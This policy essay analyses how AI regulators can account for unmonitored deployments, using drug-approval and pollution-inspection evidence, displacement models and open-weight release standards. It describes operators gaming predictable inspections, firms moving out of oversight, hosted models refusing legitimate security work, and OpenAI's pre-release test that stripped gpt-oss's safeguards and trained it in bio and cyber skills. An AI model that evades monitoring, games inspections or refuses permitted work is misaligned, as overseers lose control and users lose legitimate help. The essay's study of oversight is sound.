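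In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly rejected the evidence as inadequate, and the company never got permission to sell it. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey could refuse approval because the company had not shown the drug was safe, without having to prove it was harmful. But the company could legally give the drug to doctors for research, and it supplied more than 1,000 of them, so some American children were harmed too. Similarly, a licence that applied only to public release would not cover AI systems in internal use.

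Congress tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to show that a drug worked and barring them from selling it until the FDA actively approved it. A review of about 3,400 older products under the new standard found roughly 1,000 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 40 to about 16, and he blamed the law for most of the fall. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had one too. However much of the decline the law caused, some patients probably suffered because useful drugs arrived late or never, and those patients were much harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug.

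The FDA later created a faster approval route for drugs that treat some serious diseases. deVadoss explains that this accelerated approval depends on further studies after the drug goes on sale, and that the FDA may withdraw approval if those studies fail. A regulator could treat a hosted AI model in the same way, because the developer can switch it off. Conditional approval makes much less sense for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

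## The case for extending inspection

Presuming that uninspected systems are unsafe affects only the holders of these systems who come forward or get caught. A regulator can also search for the rest. On this view, the regulator should reduce the number of unmonitored systems before changing the standard for monitored ones.

In the running example, each of the 200 unmonitored deployments has an annual incident probability of 0.003. If the regulator brings 100 of them under inspection and holds them to the ordinary standard of 0.001, it prevents 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 expected incidents a year. It could prevent the same number by tightening the standard for all 800 monitored deployments from 0.001 to 0.00075, since 800 × 0.00025 is also 0.2.

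The choice then depends on cost. At the illustrative price of $100/p a year, the tighter standard would cost the 800 deployments another $26.7 million. Bringing the 100 newly inspected deployments to 0.001 would cost an extra $6.7 million. Inspection is therefore cheaper if the regulator can find and check these systems for less than $20 million a year, or $200,000 each. If five specialists costing $1,500 a day each spent 20 business days on a system, the check would cost $150,000, leaving $50,000 to find it. The regulator could spend less if many of the deployments ran the same model, because it could test the model once and then check only each site's safeguards and how the model is used there.

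Tightening the standard and extending inspection both get more expensive as they go further. Tightening the standard from 0.00075 to 0.0005 prevents another 0.2 incidents but costs $53.3 million, twice as much as the first step. Inspectors will find the conspicuous systems first and spend more on each one after that. A regulator that wants the most safety for the money will probably do some of both.

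Inspection can be worthwhile even if a tighter standard isn't. If every incident does $100 million of harm, preventing 0.2 incidents is worth $20 million, less than the $26.7 million that tightening the standard would cost. Inspection would still be worth up to $133,000 per system after the holders' own costs, although the five specialists would be too expensive.

These figures assume that the regulator finds systems of average risk. It gains nothing by inspecting firms that already meet the standard, and it gains twice as much from finding a system with a risk of 0.005 as from finding one of average risk.

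### Registers and incident reports

The simplest way to find systems is to make developers declare them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would have to register frontier models before deploying them. Each entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power, security measures and test results. Unlike a licence, registration would not require a model to meet any standard.

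Developers who failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses that use frontier models would also have to check that those models were registered. This may matter more than the fine, because a developer that avoided registration would lose its law-abiding customers. But criminals would ignore the rule, and a register of models would not show how many copies of each model exist.

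Registers in other industries work partly because officials check them. The American programme for dangerous biological agents requires laboratories to declare which agents they handle and who has access. McKernon and colleagues report that inspectors then confirm this information. An AI register without inspections would mostly describe firms already willing to be open.

Entries can also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers review their entries twice a year, but the host of a model can change it at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that offer models through an API. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek, for instance, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Six of the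 nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage independent testing.

Some of the 800 "monitored" deployments may therefore have changed since anyone tested them. A regulator that wants to extend inspection should recheck those systems as well as look for new ones.

Incident reports can expose a deployment that nobody registered, because they start from the harm and lead back to the system. Stein and Dunlop (2024) explain in *Safe beyond sale* that this takes cooperation, because the host of a model knows which businesses use it, those businesses know what they use it for, and the people affected may be the only ones who know that something went wrong.

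In June 2024, when Stein and Dunlop were writing, all AI incident reporting was voluntary. The EU's AI Act has since made some reporting compulsory, but many countries have made little progress. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

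Information about near misses is particularly valuable because a regulator that waits for serious incidents learns too late that a system is dangerous. Near misses are also the easiest events to hide, since there is often no victim to complain.

### What cloud companies and chips can show

Many unmonitored systems run on rented computers, and the companies that own those computers know who is paying. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI while people are using it. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. Two could be ready in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The table shows five that would help an inspector.

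| Method | Readiness | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts and request logs | In commercial use | Who sent which requests |
| Counts of text processed | In commercial use | How heavily a customer uses a model |
| Signed record from secure hardware | Two to three years | Which model is running |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Five to ten years | Which model produced a given answer |
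| Energy use per request | Speculative | Roughly how much computing a request took |

A rating of "in commercial use" means only that the technology exists. Companies built most of it for billing and preventing abuse, and it may not meet a regulator's needs. For example, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of content storage. Google's standard period is 90 days. An inspector who arrived six weeks after an incident might find records at Google but not at OpenAI. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second assessor checked seven of them and agreed with Ansari on five.

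Identity checks work best against people who make little effort to avoid them. Policy researchers first proposed them for the small number of customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model. Far more customers use models than train them, and their requests are much smaller, with many sent by software. Someone misusing a model can open several accounts and send a few requests from each. If a customer runs its own copy of a model on rented processors, the cloud company can see how much computing the customer buys but usually not which model the customer is running.

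Secure hardware could fill that gap. Some chips contain a protected area that can produce a signed record of the software running inside it, so an inspector could confirm that a deployment uses the version evaluators tested. Nvidia has documented this feature for two of its AI chips, but none of the four providers in Ansari's study offered it through its AI service.

Other proposals would have chips report their location or data centres report their power consumption. These reports would help a regulator find large undeclared facilities, but would not show what the computers were doing. Like a cap on training computation, they would also become less useful as algorithms improved.

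Nearly all these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the computers. Ansari found none adequate against a government running a model in its own data centre, and rated 17 of the 20 inadequate.

### Inspection without warning

An inspector who visits a firm can find things that no register or cloud company would reveal, such as a model running on the firm's own server. But inspecting every firm would be too expensive, so the regulator has to decide which firms to visit and when. Pollution control provides good evidence on both questions.

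The EPA uses fixed monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particulate pollution. To save money, it has let many sites measure on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

The study covered 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the normal difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been clean. Sites that took measurements every day had no gap. When the EPA retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their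 pollution to other days.

Local governments, which face penalties if a county fails, probably helped. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy.

More frequent monitoring seems to reduce the problem. At sites that took measurements one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites that were far from a daily monitor. A site cost about $21,000 a year when it took measurements one day in six and $41,000 when it took them daily, so the EPA could have had six times as many measurements for about twice the money.

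More inspections don't always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose, because officials were already concentrating on the factories they expected to be dirtiest. Some of those factories could expect ten inspections a year, while half of all factories got fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

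Zou's study shows the danger of inspecting at predictable times, and the Indian experiment shows the value of using some knowledge to choose whom to inspect. The findings are compatible because a regulator can pick the firms it considers most dangerous and still arrive without warning.

An AI regulator will find it harder than the Indian officials did to choose the right firms to inspect. The officials had poor information about pollution, but they knew which factories existed. An AI regulator would need some random inspections to learn what kinds of firm run risky systems, and could then choose more of its targets deliberately. It should still inspect a few firms at random, because otherwise it would never discover that it was targeting the wrong ones.

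AI operators can also prepare for an inspection more easily than factories. A factory that cuts its emissions for a day usually loses production, but an AI operator can switch on a filter or swap in a safer model in seconds. The difference between inspected and uninspected behaviour could therefore be much larger than 1.6%.

Logs let inspectors of AI systems examine past days, which matters because serious incidents are so rare that a visiting inspector would almost never see one. Even at a probability of 0.003 a year, the chance of an incident on any given day is less than one in 100,000. But logs help only if the operator keeps them and can't alter them.

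### Estimating what nobody has seen

The regulator cannot directly measure the total harm from AI, so it has to estimate the part that comes from unmonitored systems. For the fixed risk budget, the tightened standard depends only on the total number of incidents these systems cause each year, which is 0.6 in the running example. The regulator therefore doesn't need separate estimates of how many of these systems there are and how dangerous each one is.

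An estimate based on reported incidents would almost certainly be too low. If only a third of the incidents were reported, the regulator would count an average of 0.2 a year. It would then set the standard at (1 − 0.2)/800 = 0.001, which is the original rule. The regulator would think it was within budget, while the expected number of incidents stayed at 1.4 a year.

Incidents are undercounted partly because victims of a fraud may not know that the criminals used AI. A company with an undeclared system also has a reason not to report an accident, since the report would reveal the system.

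Organisations that measure their own performance may also stop measuring when they expect bad results. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. The researchers found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

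A regulator can correct for undercounting if it has a second source. For instance, it could check how many of a sample of AI-related insurance claims also appear in its incident reports. If a third do, it should multiply its count by three. The corrected count still leaves out incidents that neither insurers nor the regulator recognised as involving AI.

To plan inspections, the regulator also needs to know how many systems are undeclared. It could borrow a method from biologists, who count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose cloud records reveal 40 undeclared deployments and public tips reveal 30, with six on both lists. The tips cover six of the 40 deployments in the cloud records, or 15%. If they cover 15% of all undeclared deployments, the total is 30/0.15, or 200.

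This works only if being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. Large companies' systems are probably easier to find for both lists, which would make the estimate too low. A private copy on a laptop might have no chance of appearing on either list, so the method would miss it.

Random inspections avoid the first problem. If inspectors visited 500 of a country's 10,000 technology firms and found ten with one undeclared deployment each, they could estimate that 2% of all the firms, or 200, had one, though the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 365. The inspectors could also test the ten systems, which would give the regulator its first direct evidence about how risky such systems are. But the estimate would cover only technology firms, and many undeclared systems may be elsewhere.

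Cloud companies could provide less intrusive data. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. A regulator could similarly ask cloud companies how many customers in each industry appear to be running AI models, without asking for names.

### Privacy, cost and power

Most people who use AI are doing nothing wrong, and inspection could expose what they do. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow it. Even an accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people. If 100 of a cloud company's million customers were criminals, a filter that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 lawful customers. Only about one in every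 hundred flagged customers would be a criminal.

This objection is strong against reading everyone's messages but weaker against inspecting deployments. To find an undeclared system, a regulator needs to know which organisation is running it and roughly how heavily people use it. The regulator doesn't need to read the content of requests unless it has a specific reason to investigate. Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring use only at businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries.

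Inspection programmes also need large budgets. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) reports that a pollution inspection costs $2,000 to $5,000 and that inspectors carried out about 20,000 a year between 1985 and 2001. Even at the lowest price, that is $40 million a year. A thorough examination of an AI system would probably cost far more. If each cost $150,000, the American government's AI testing centre could pay for about 66 a year by spending its entire $10 million budget on them. Extending inspection is therefore realistic only for governments willing to pay for it or to charge the firms they inspect.

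Inspection also gives power to whoever carries it out. Google and Amazon sell AI services as well as computing, so they could learn a lot about their competitors from identity checks. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the register themselves with little outsourcing, but that would give the state a list of powerful AI systems. A government that could also order cloud companies to cut off a customer might use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. A sensible safeguard would be to leave detailed records with the cloud companies and require a court order before officials can see them.

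Countries without their own frontier developers may accept these risks more readily. They have little influence over how companies train models, so inspecting how people use those models may be the only control they have.

Private copies are the hardest systems to reach, and Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring them. Chip-level reporting might eventually cover the processors in large data centres, but extending it to every laptop would mean monitoring most of the population to find a few dangerous users.

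Some unmonitored risk will therefore remain, and the regulator will have to decide how to allow for it. Suppose that 60 of the 200 unmonitored deployments run on personal computers and the regulator inspects the other 140. The 60 would still be expected to cause 0.18 incidents a year, so the 940 monitored deployments would need a standard of (1 − 0.18)/940, or about 0.00087. That would cost them about $14 million a year more than the original rule, compared with $80 million more if the regulator only tightened the standard.

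## Whether stricter rules push activity out of sight

The uniform tightened standard depends on the 800 monitored deployments staying monitored. But a firm that finds the standard too expensive can switch to a private copy of a model, buy from a supplier the regulator cannot reach, or stop reporting what it runs. This is *displacement* (economists call it leakage), the movement of users or developers from regulated to unregulated systems because of the rules.

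### The break-even point

In the running example, tightening the standard from 0.001 to 0.0005 cuts expected incidents from 1.4 to 1.0 a year. If a deployment then leaves the monitored group, its annual incident probability rises from 0.0005 to 0.003, which adds 0.0025 to the total. The reduction of 0.4 is therefore erased if 160 of the 800 monitored deployments leave (0.4/0.0025 = 160), or 20%. The remaining 640 would together spend an extra $64 million a year, and expected incidents would still be 1.4 a year.

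The risk budget becomes impossible to meet even sooner, because after 134 departures the 334 unmonitored deployments use up the budget of one incident by themselves. If only 80 leave, the expected total is 1.2 incidents, and the regulator would have to tighten the standard to about 0.00022 to get back to 1.0. That would give the remaining 720 a stronger reason to leave.

For any new standard, the share of monitored deployments that must leave to cancel the gain is:

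(old standard − new standard) / (q − new standard)

The table applies this to four standards, using the earlier illustrative safety cost of $100/p a year.

| New standard | Incidents prevented if nobody leaves | Departures that cancel the gain | Safety cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 | 0.2 | 89 (11%) | $133,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4 | 160 (20%) | $200,000 |
| 0.00025 | 0.6 | 218 (27%) | $400,000 |
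| 0.0001 | 0.72 | 248 (31%) | $1 million |

As a standard gets stricter, more activity can move out of sight before the standard does more harm than good. But the burden of complying rises much faster than this break-even share, so displacement is a more serious objection to a very strict standard than to a moderate one.

Whether firms leave depends on how much they save. On the same cost assumption, a firm running an unmonitored system at 0.003 spends about $33,000 a year on safety, so leaving saves it about $67,000 a year under the original standard and $167,000 under the tightened one. It must weigh that saving against the cost of hardware and staff, a possibly worse model, and the risk of getting caught. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors to run DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000, which is $64,000 a year if they last four years. Leaving might be worthwhile for a bank with its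 own engineers, but probably not for a small clinic.

The effect also depends on who leaves. A careful hospital that moves to a private copy might have an incident probability of 0.0015, well below the average for unmonitored systems, and 400 such departures would be needed to cancel the gain. If the firms that leave are reckless ones whose probability rises to 0.01, about 42 are enough, so a regulator that only counted departures would not know whether its rule was working.

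### What pollution rules show about leakage

Environmental economists have studied the same problem for decades, because pollution laws often cover only some of the factories that make a product. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, analysed an industry with a few large producers and found that partial regulation can leave total emissions higher than no regulation when the regulated producers are cleaner than the unregulated ones. Suppose a regulated power plant emits half a ton of carbon dioxide for each unit of electricity and its unregulated rivals emit a full ton. If the rule leads the cleaner plant to make 100 fewer units and its rivals to make 80 more, the plant's emissions fall by 50 tons but its rivals' emissions rise by 80, a net increase of 30 tons.

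But a rule that covers only the dirtier producers shifts production to their cleaner rivals. Extending the rule to everyone removes the rivals' advantage, so emissions can be higher under complete regulation than under partial regulation. Fowlie shows that partial regulation can even be better for society overall.

In the running example, the monitored systems are the safer ones, so pushing activity out of sight makes it more dangerous. That may not be true of every kind of AI use. A public chatbot that anyone can misuse may be more dangerous than a private copy that a hospital's staff use for one task. A rule that led the hospital to switch from the chatbot to an unmonitored private copy might do no harm.

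Fowlie also simulated a limit on greenhouse gas emissions from California's electricity sector. A limit that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about a third of the reductions of a limit that covered them, at more than twice the cost per ton. California would therefore have paid at least roughly two-thirds as much in total. Leakage made the partial rule wasteful, but it still reduced emissions.

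The form of a rule affects how much leakage it causes. A tax on emissions gives factories a reason to become cleaner, but it also makes their goods more expensive, so they sell less. Lower sales reduce emissions if people buy fewer goods overall, but if people buy the same goods from an untaxed factory, emissions may not fall, and could even rise. An intensity standard instead limits emissions per unit of output. Holland (2009) found in *Taxes and Trading versus Intensity Standards* that, under certain conditions, such a standard does better than even the best possible tax when production can move.

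This is because an intensity standard implicitly subsidizes output. Suppose a factory emits half a ton for each unit it makes. A tax of $20 a ton adds $10 to the cost of every unit. A limit of half a ton per unit adds nothing to the cost of a factory that already meets it, and lets the factory emit another half ton for each extra unit it makes. Its prices therefore rise less than under the tax, and fewer customers go elsewhere. If production can't move, the subsidy is a defect because it encourages people to buy too much of a polluting product.

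Holland did not study AI, but there is a fairly close analogy. On the earlier cost assumptions, a firm would choose 0.001 under either the original standard of 0.001 or a charge of $100 million for each expected incident. The standard would cost the firm $100,000 a year, while the charge would cost it $200,000 because it would pay for the remaining risk as well as for safety. Under the charge, the firm would save $167,000 by leaving, as much as under a standard twice as strict. A regulator worried about displacement should therefore prefer the standard to the charge.

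A limit on serious incidents per million requests would be even closer to an intensity standard. Under a limit per deployment, a hospital with a million requests a year must make each request ten times safer than a clinic with 100,000, so the busiest services have the most reason to leave. A limit per million requests would avoid this, but total risk would grow with use.

*Emissions taxes versus intensity standards* (Holland, 2012) finds that adding a consumption tax improves an intensity standard and may prevent leakage. Buyers pay the tax wherever the goods were made, so they can't avoid it by buying goods made elsewhere. A government could similarly charge companies for using foreign AI services, but it could not collect from someone using a private copy of an AI system that it didn't know about.

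### A weak floor can reduce the developer's effort

Rules can also backfire when no company leaves to avoid them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add.

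In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, s, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution. If the developer contributes a, the specialist contributes b, and they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: 0.5s − a²

Specialist: 0.5s − b²

where s = a + b. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each earns 0.1875.

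Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer no longer has to contribute anything, because the law will make the specialist do all the work. The specialist earns only 0.0049, which is still better than giving up. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

Safety can fall further than this. If the two companies split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will backfire in this version of the game however the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

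The result changes if the regulator sets a floor for both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25, so safety doubles and both are better off. They could not have relied on a voluntary agreement, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer worse off than before. The legal requirement assures each company that the other will do its share. Whether stronger rules help therefore depends on where the regulator sets them.

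This model assumes that companies comply, customers pay for safety, and the developer would invest in it without regulation. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any, so a minimum standard could not reduce it. Still, the result is a warning to a regulator that checks only the businesses using AI, because all of them might pass inspection while the developer of the underlying model invests less in safety than before.

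### Rules that change how a model is released

A developer can also respond to regulation by publishing or withholding a model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator that scores openness from 0, for an unreleased model, to 1, for one that anyone can download in full and use without restriction. The regulator sets a threshold, and a developer whose model scores below it pays a penalty, such as the cost of legal duties from which open models are exempt.

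A developer that meets the threshold loses revenue and has to document and release the model, but it gains reputation and no longer has to run the model for every customer. Suppose full openness would cost a developer $10 million after counting these gains. Meeting a threshold of 0.5 would then cost about $5 million. If the penalty is $3 million, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model almost completely closed. It would open the model enough to comply if the regulator raised the penalty to $6 million or lowered the threshold to 0.25, which would cost about $2.5 million to meet.

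Raising the penalty alone pushes developers towards openness. They close their models when the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, developers withdraw their models from the market, which is the worst result for everyone in the game.

Qiu and colleagues treat openness as generally beneficial and leave its safety risks for later work. But an incentive to release models openly can be a problem for a safety regulator, as MacCarthy warned about rules that test only closed models. A single release could move many deployments out of the regulator's sight. In the running example, suppose a developer released a model that ran 160 of the 800 monitored deployments. If all those customers switched to private copies, the entire gain from the tightened standard could be lost. The EU avoids much of this problem by denying its open-source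 exemption to the most capable models.

### When regulating the largest firms changes the others

Regulating some firms can also improve the behaviour of others. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) simulated a market of five firms, each with GPT-4 deciding how much to produce and invest. Their market shares were 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Without regulation, the four largest held back production, which kept prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level on average.

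The researchers then "regulated" the largest firm by replacing GPT-4 with a program that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round, and prices fell. When they did the same to the two largest firms, prices came close to the competitive level even though GPT-4 still ran the other three, because holding back production is profitable only if the big firms do it too.

This is weak evidence about safety rules. The firms did not sell AI, the rule was about production, and each version of the market had only three runs. The regulator also controlled the largest firms' decisions completely, which no real regulator does. Most importantly, the effect spread through a shared price. Safety could spread in a similar way if, for instance, hospitals began to expect every supplier to provide the safeguards required of the largest ones. But that pressure would not affect a criminal running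 a private copy, who has no customers to lose.

### The argument that restriction moves risk elsewhere

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case that restricting open-weight models could reduce safety. Most countries can't train advanced models, so downloadable ones are often their best route to AI they control. If governments restrict access to these models without providing a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use unofficial channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that auditors can now partly see would then move to places where they can see very little of it.

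The argument is plausible but narrower than a general objection to regulation. Gomes expects much less displacement if governments combine restrictions with a good alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. He himself would rather allow wide distribution and build checks into the chips.

His evidence, however, mostly concerns other things:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade controls on hardware, which is valuable and scarce. It doesn't show how many users would replace a restricted model with an unmonitored one.
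- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That growth happened while open-weight models were widely available, so restrictions on them can't explain it.
- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is closer, because it concerns people ignoring a ban. But it doesn't say how many employees did so, or whether the ban had reduced their number. Many of the tools were probably ordinary hosted chatbots, whose owners can see every request.

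Gomes has identified a way that restrictions could fail, but he hasn't shown how often it happens. A regulator can't tell from his evidence whether stricter rules would push 2% or 40% of monitored deployments out of sight.

### Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026

Better evidence would come from users who changed models because of safeguards or rules rather than price. The clearest case is Hugging Face, which switched to an open-weight model after closed ones blocked its investigation of the July 2026 break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team ran the replacement, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that "refused a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

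In this case the order of events is known, and price was not the stated reason for the change. But the case involved one task by one company with unusual expertise. Hugging Face also valued keeping the attacker's data and stolen credentials inside its own systems, and it said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report, OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted users. This suggests that a developer can win back some legitimate users without removing safeguards for everyone.

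Other accounts from security specialists support this but give no numbers. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says inconsistent limits are pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. But Paolo Stagno of the company CrowdFense prefers local models because he doesn't want newly discovered software flaws to leak through a cloud service or end up in training data. He might use a local model even if the hosted ones refused nothing.

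All these people work in security, where a legitimate request can look exactly like an attack. A bank using a chatbot to answer customers would run into such refusals much less often. These cases also involve safeguards that companies chose for themselves, so they are weak evidence of how firms would respond to a regulator's standard.

A US government order in June 2026 came closer to a test, by telling Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 30 June Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Fable's customers therefore had to find an alternative for more than two weeks, for reasons unrelated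 to price.

Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, saw the suspension as an opening for Chinese competitors. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the following week. The model rivalled leading American ones at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The suspension's effect is therefore hard to measure, because some customers may have switched for the lower price or to try a new model.

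Usage rankings don't show which of these reasons applies. SBS Star's *“Don’t Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market* reports that the four most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese, and emphasises their low cost. Even a proven switch on OpenRouter would not necessarily hide the activity, because the user would still be sending requests to a host that could keep records, although the regulator might have no power to demand them.

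The alternatives may also become more restricted. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. If strict rules spread, users will have fewer alternatives, though people who have already downloaded older models can keep using them.

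The limited direct evidence shows that safeguards can drive away some legitimate users, especially in cybersecurity, but it does not measure how many leave, how long they stay away, or whether they cause more harm afterwards. There is no good evidence for or against the claim that stricter rules would drive a fifth of deployments out of sight.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would follow the same customers before and after a rule changed. AI companies could give researchers anonymised records of each customer's usage, refused requests and payments. The researchers could then compare customers affected by the rule with similar customers who were not. If both groups faced the same prices and new releases, but a larger share of the affected customers left, the rule would probably be the reason.

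A company could also run an experiment. It might randomly give half of 1,000 vetted security firms a version of its AI system with fewer refusals, and charge both groups the same price. If 15% of the firms with the standard version moved their work elsewhere within six months, compared with 5% of the others, the stricter safeguards would have caused about 10% of firms to move.

Company records would show that a customer had left, but not where it went. Some customers would have moved to another monitored service, and others would have stopped using AI for that task, which may be what the regulator wanted. Researchers would need to survey a sample of former customers and promise that the regulator would not see individual answers. A survey of 400 randomly chosen firms could measure a departure rate of 20% to within about four percentage points, if the firms answered honestly. Criminals would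 not answer honestly, so the survey would mainly measure displacement among legitimate firms.

Finally, researchers would need to measure how the risk changes when a firm moves. They could test the private systems of firms that volunteered, although the volunteers would probably be safer than the rest. If the volunteers' average incident probability were already close to 0.003, the regulator could use the 20% break-even point as a reasonable upper guide. If it were much lower, the regulator would still need to find out how risky the systems were at firms that refused.

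## How open-weight models change the analysis

Firms could move to private systems, many of which begin as open-weight models. Before the developer publishes such a model, evaluators can retrain it, remove its safeguards and study its internals, and the developer can still withhold it. After publication, the developer no longer controls the copies.

The best place for an enforceable rule is therefore the decision to publish.

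### A standard for publication

The running example limits the risk of each deployment, but a developer that publishes a model doesn't know how many deployments will follow. Suppose a regulator allows each release to add at most 0.1 expected serious incidents a year. To set a limit for each copy, the regulator has to guess in advance how many altered copies people will run. If they run 50, each copy can have an annual incident probability of 0.002, but if they run 500, the limit falls to 0.0002.

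Wrongly approving a model also does harm for longer if its weights are published. Suppose a host would withdraw a dangerous model after three months, while published copies would stay useful to attackers for three years. If the monthly harm were equal, publication would make the mistake 12 times as harmful. In Kaur's method, treating a wrong approval as 1,200 times worse than a needless delay, instead of 100 times, raises the number of clean trials needed at a harm rate of 0.001 from 9,204 to about 14,170. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand more evidence, but in this example only about 50% more.

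Those trials would show little if evaluators ran them on the model as shipped, with safeguards that users can remove. The standard must concern what people can make the model do. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get it to do through further training. They would also treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted model, because more people can access it and nobody monitors their use. A regulator that adopts both recommendations should not count the same danger twice. Once it has tested the altered model, only the wider access and the lack of monitoring justify a lower threshold.

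### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Worst-case testing* means removing a model's safeguards and training it in harmful skills before release, to imitate what a capable attacker would do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

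OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them, while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to search the web, answer biology questions from public and internal collections, and find mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string.

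The researchers compared these versions with o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

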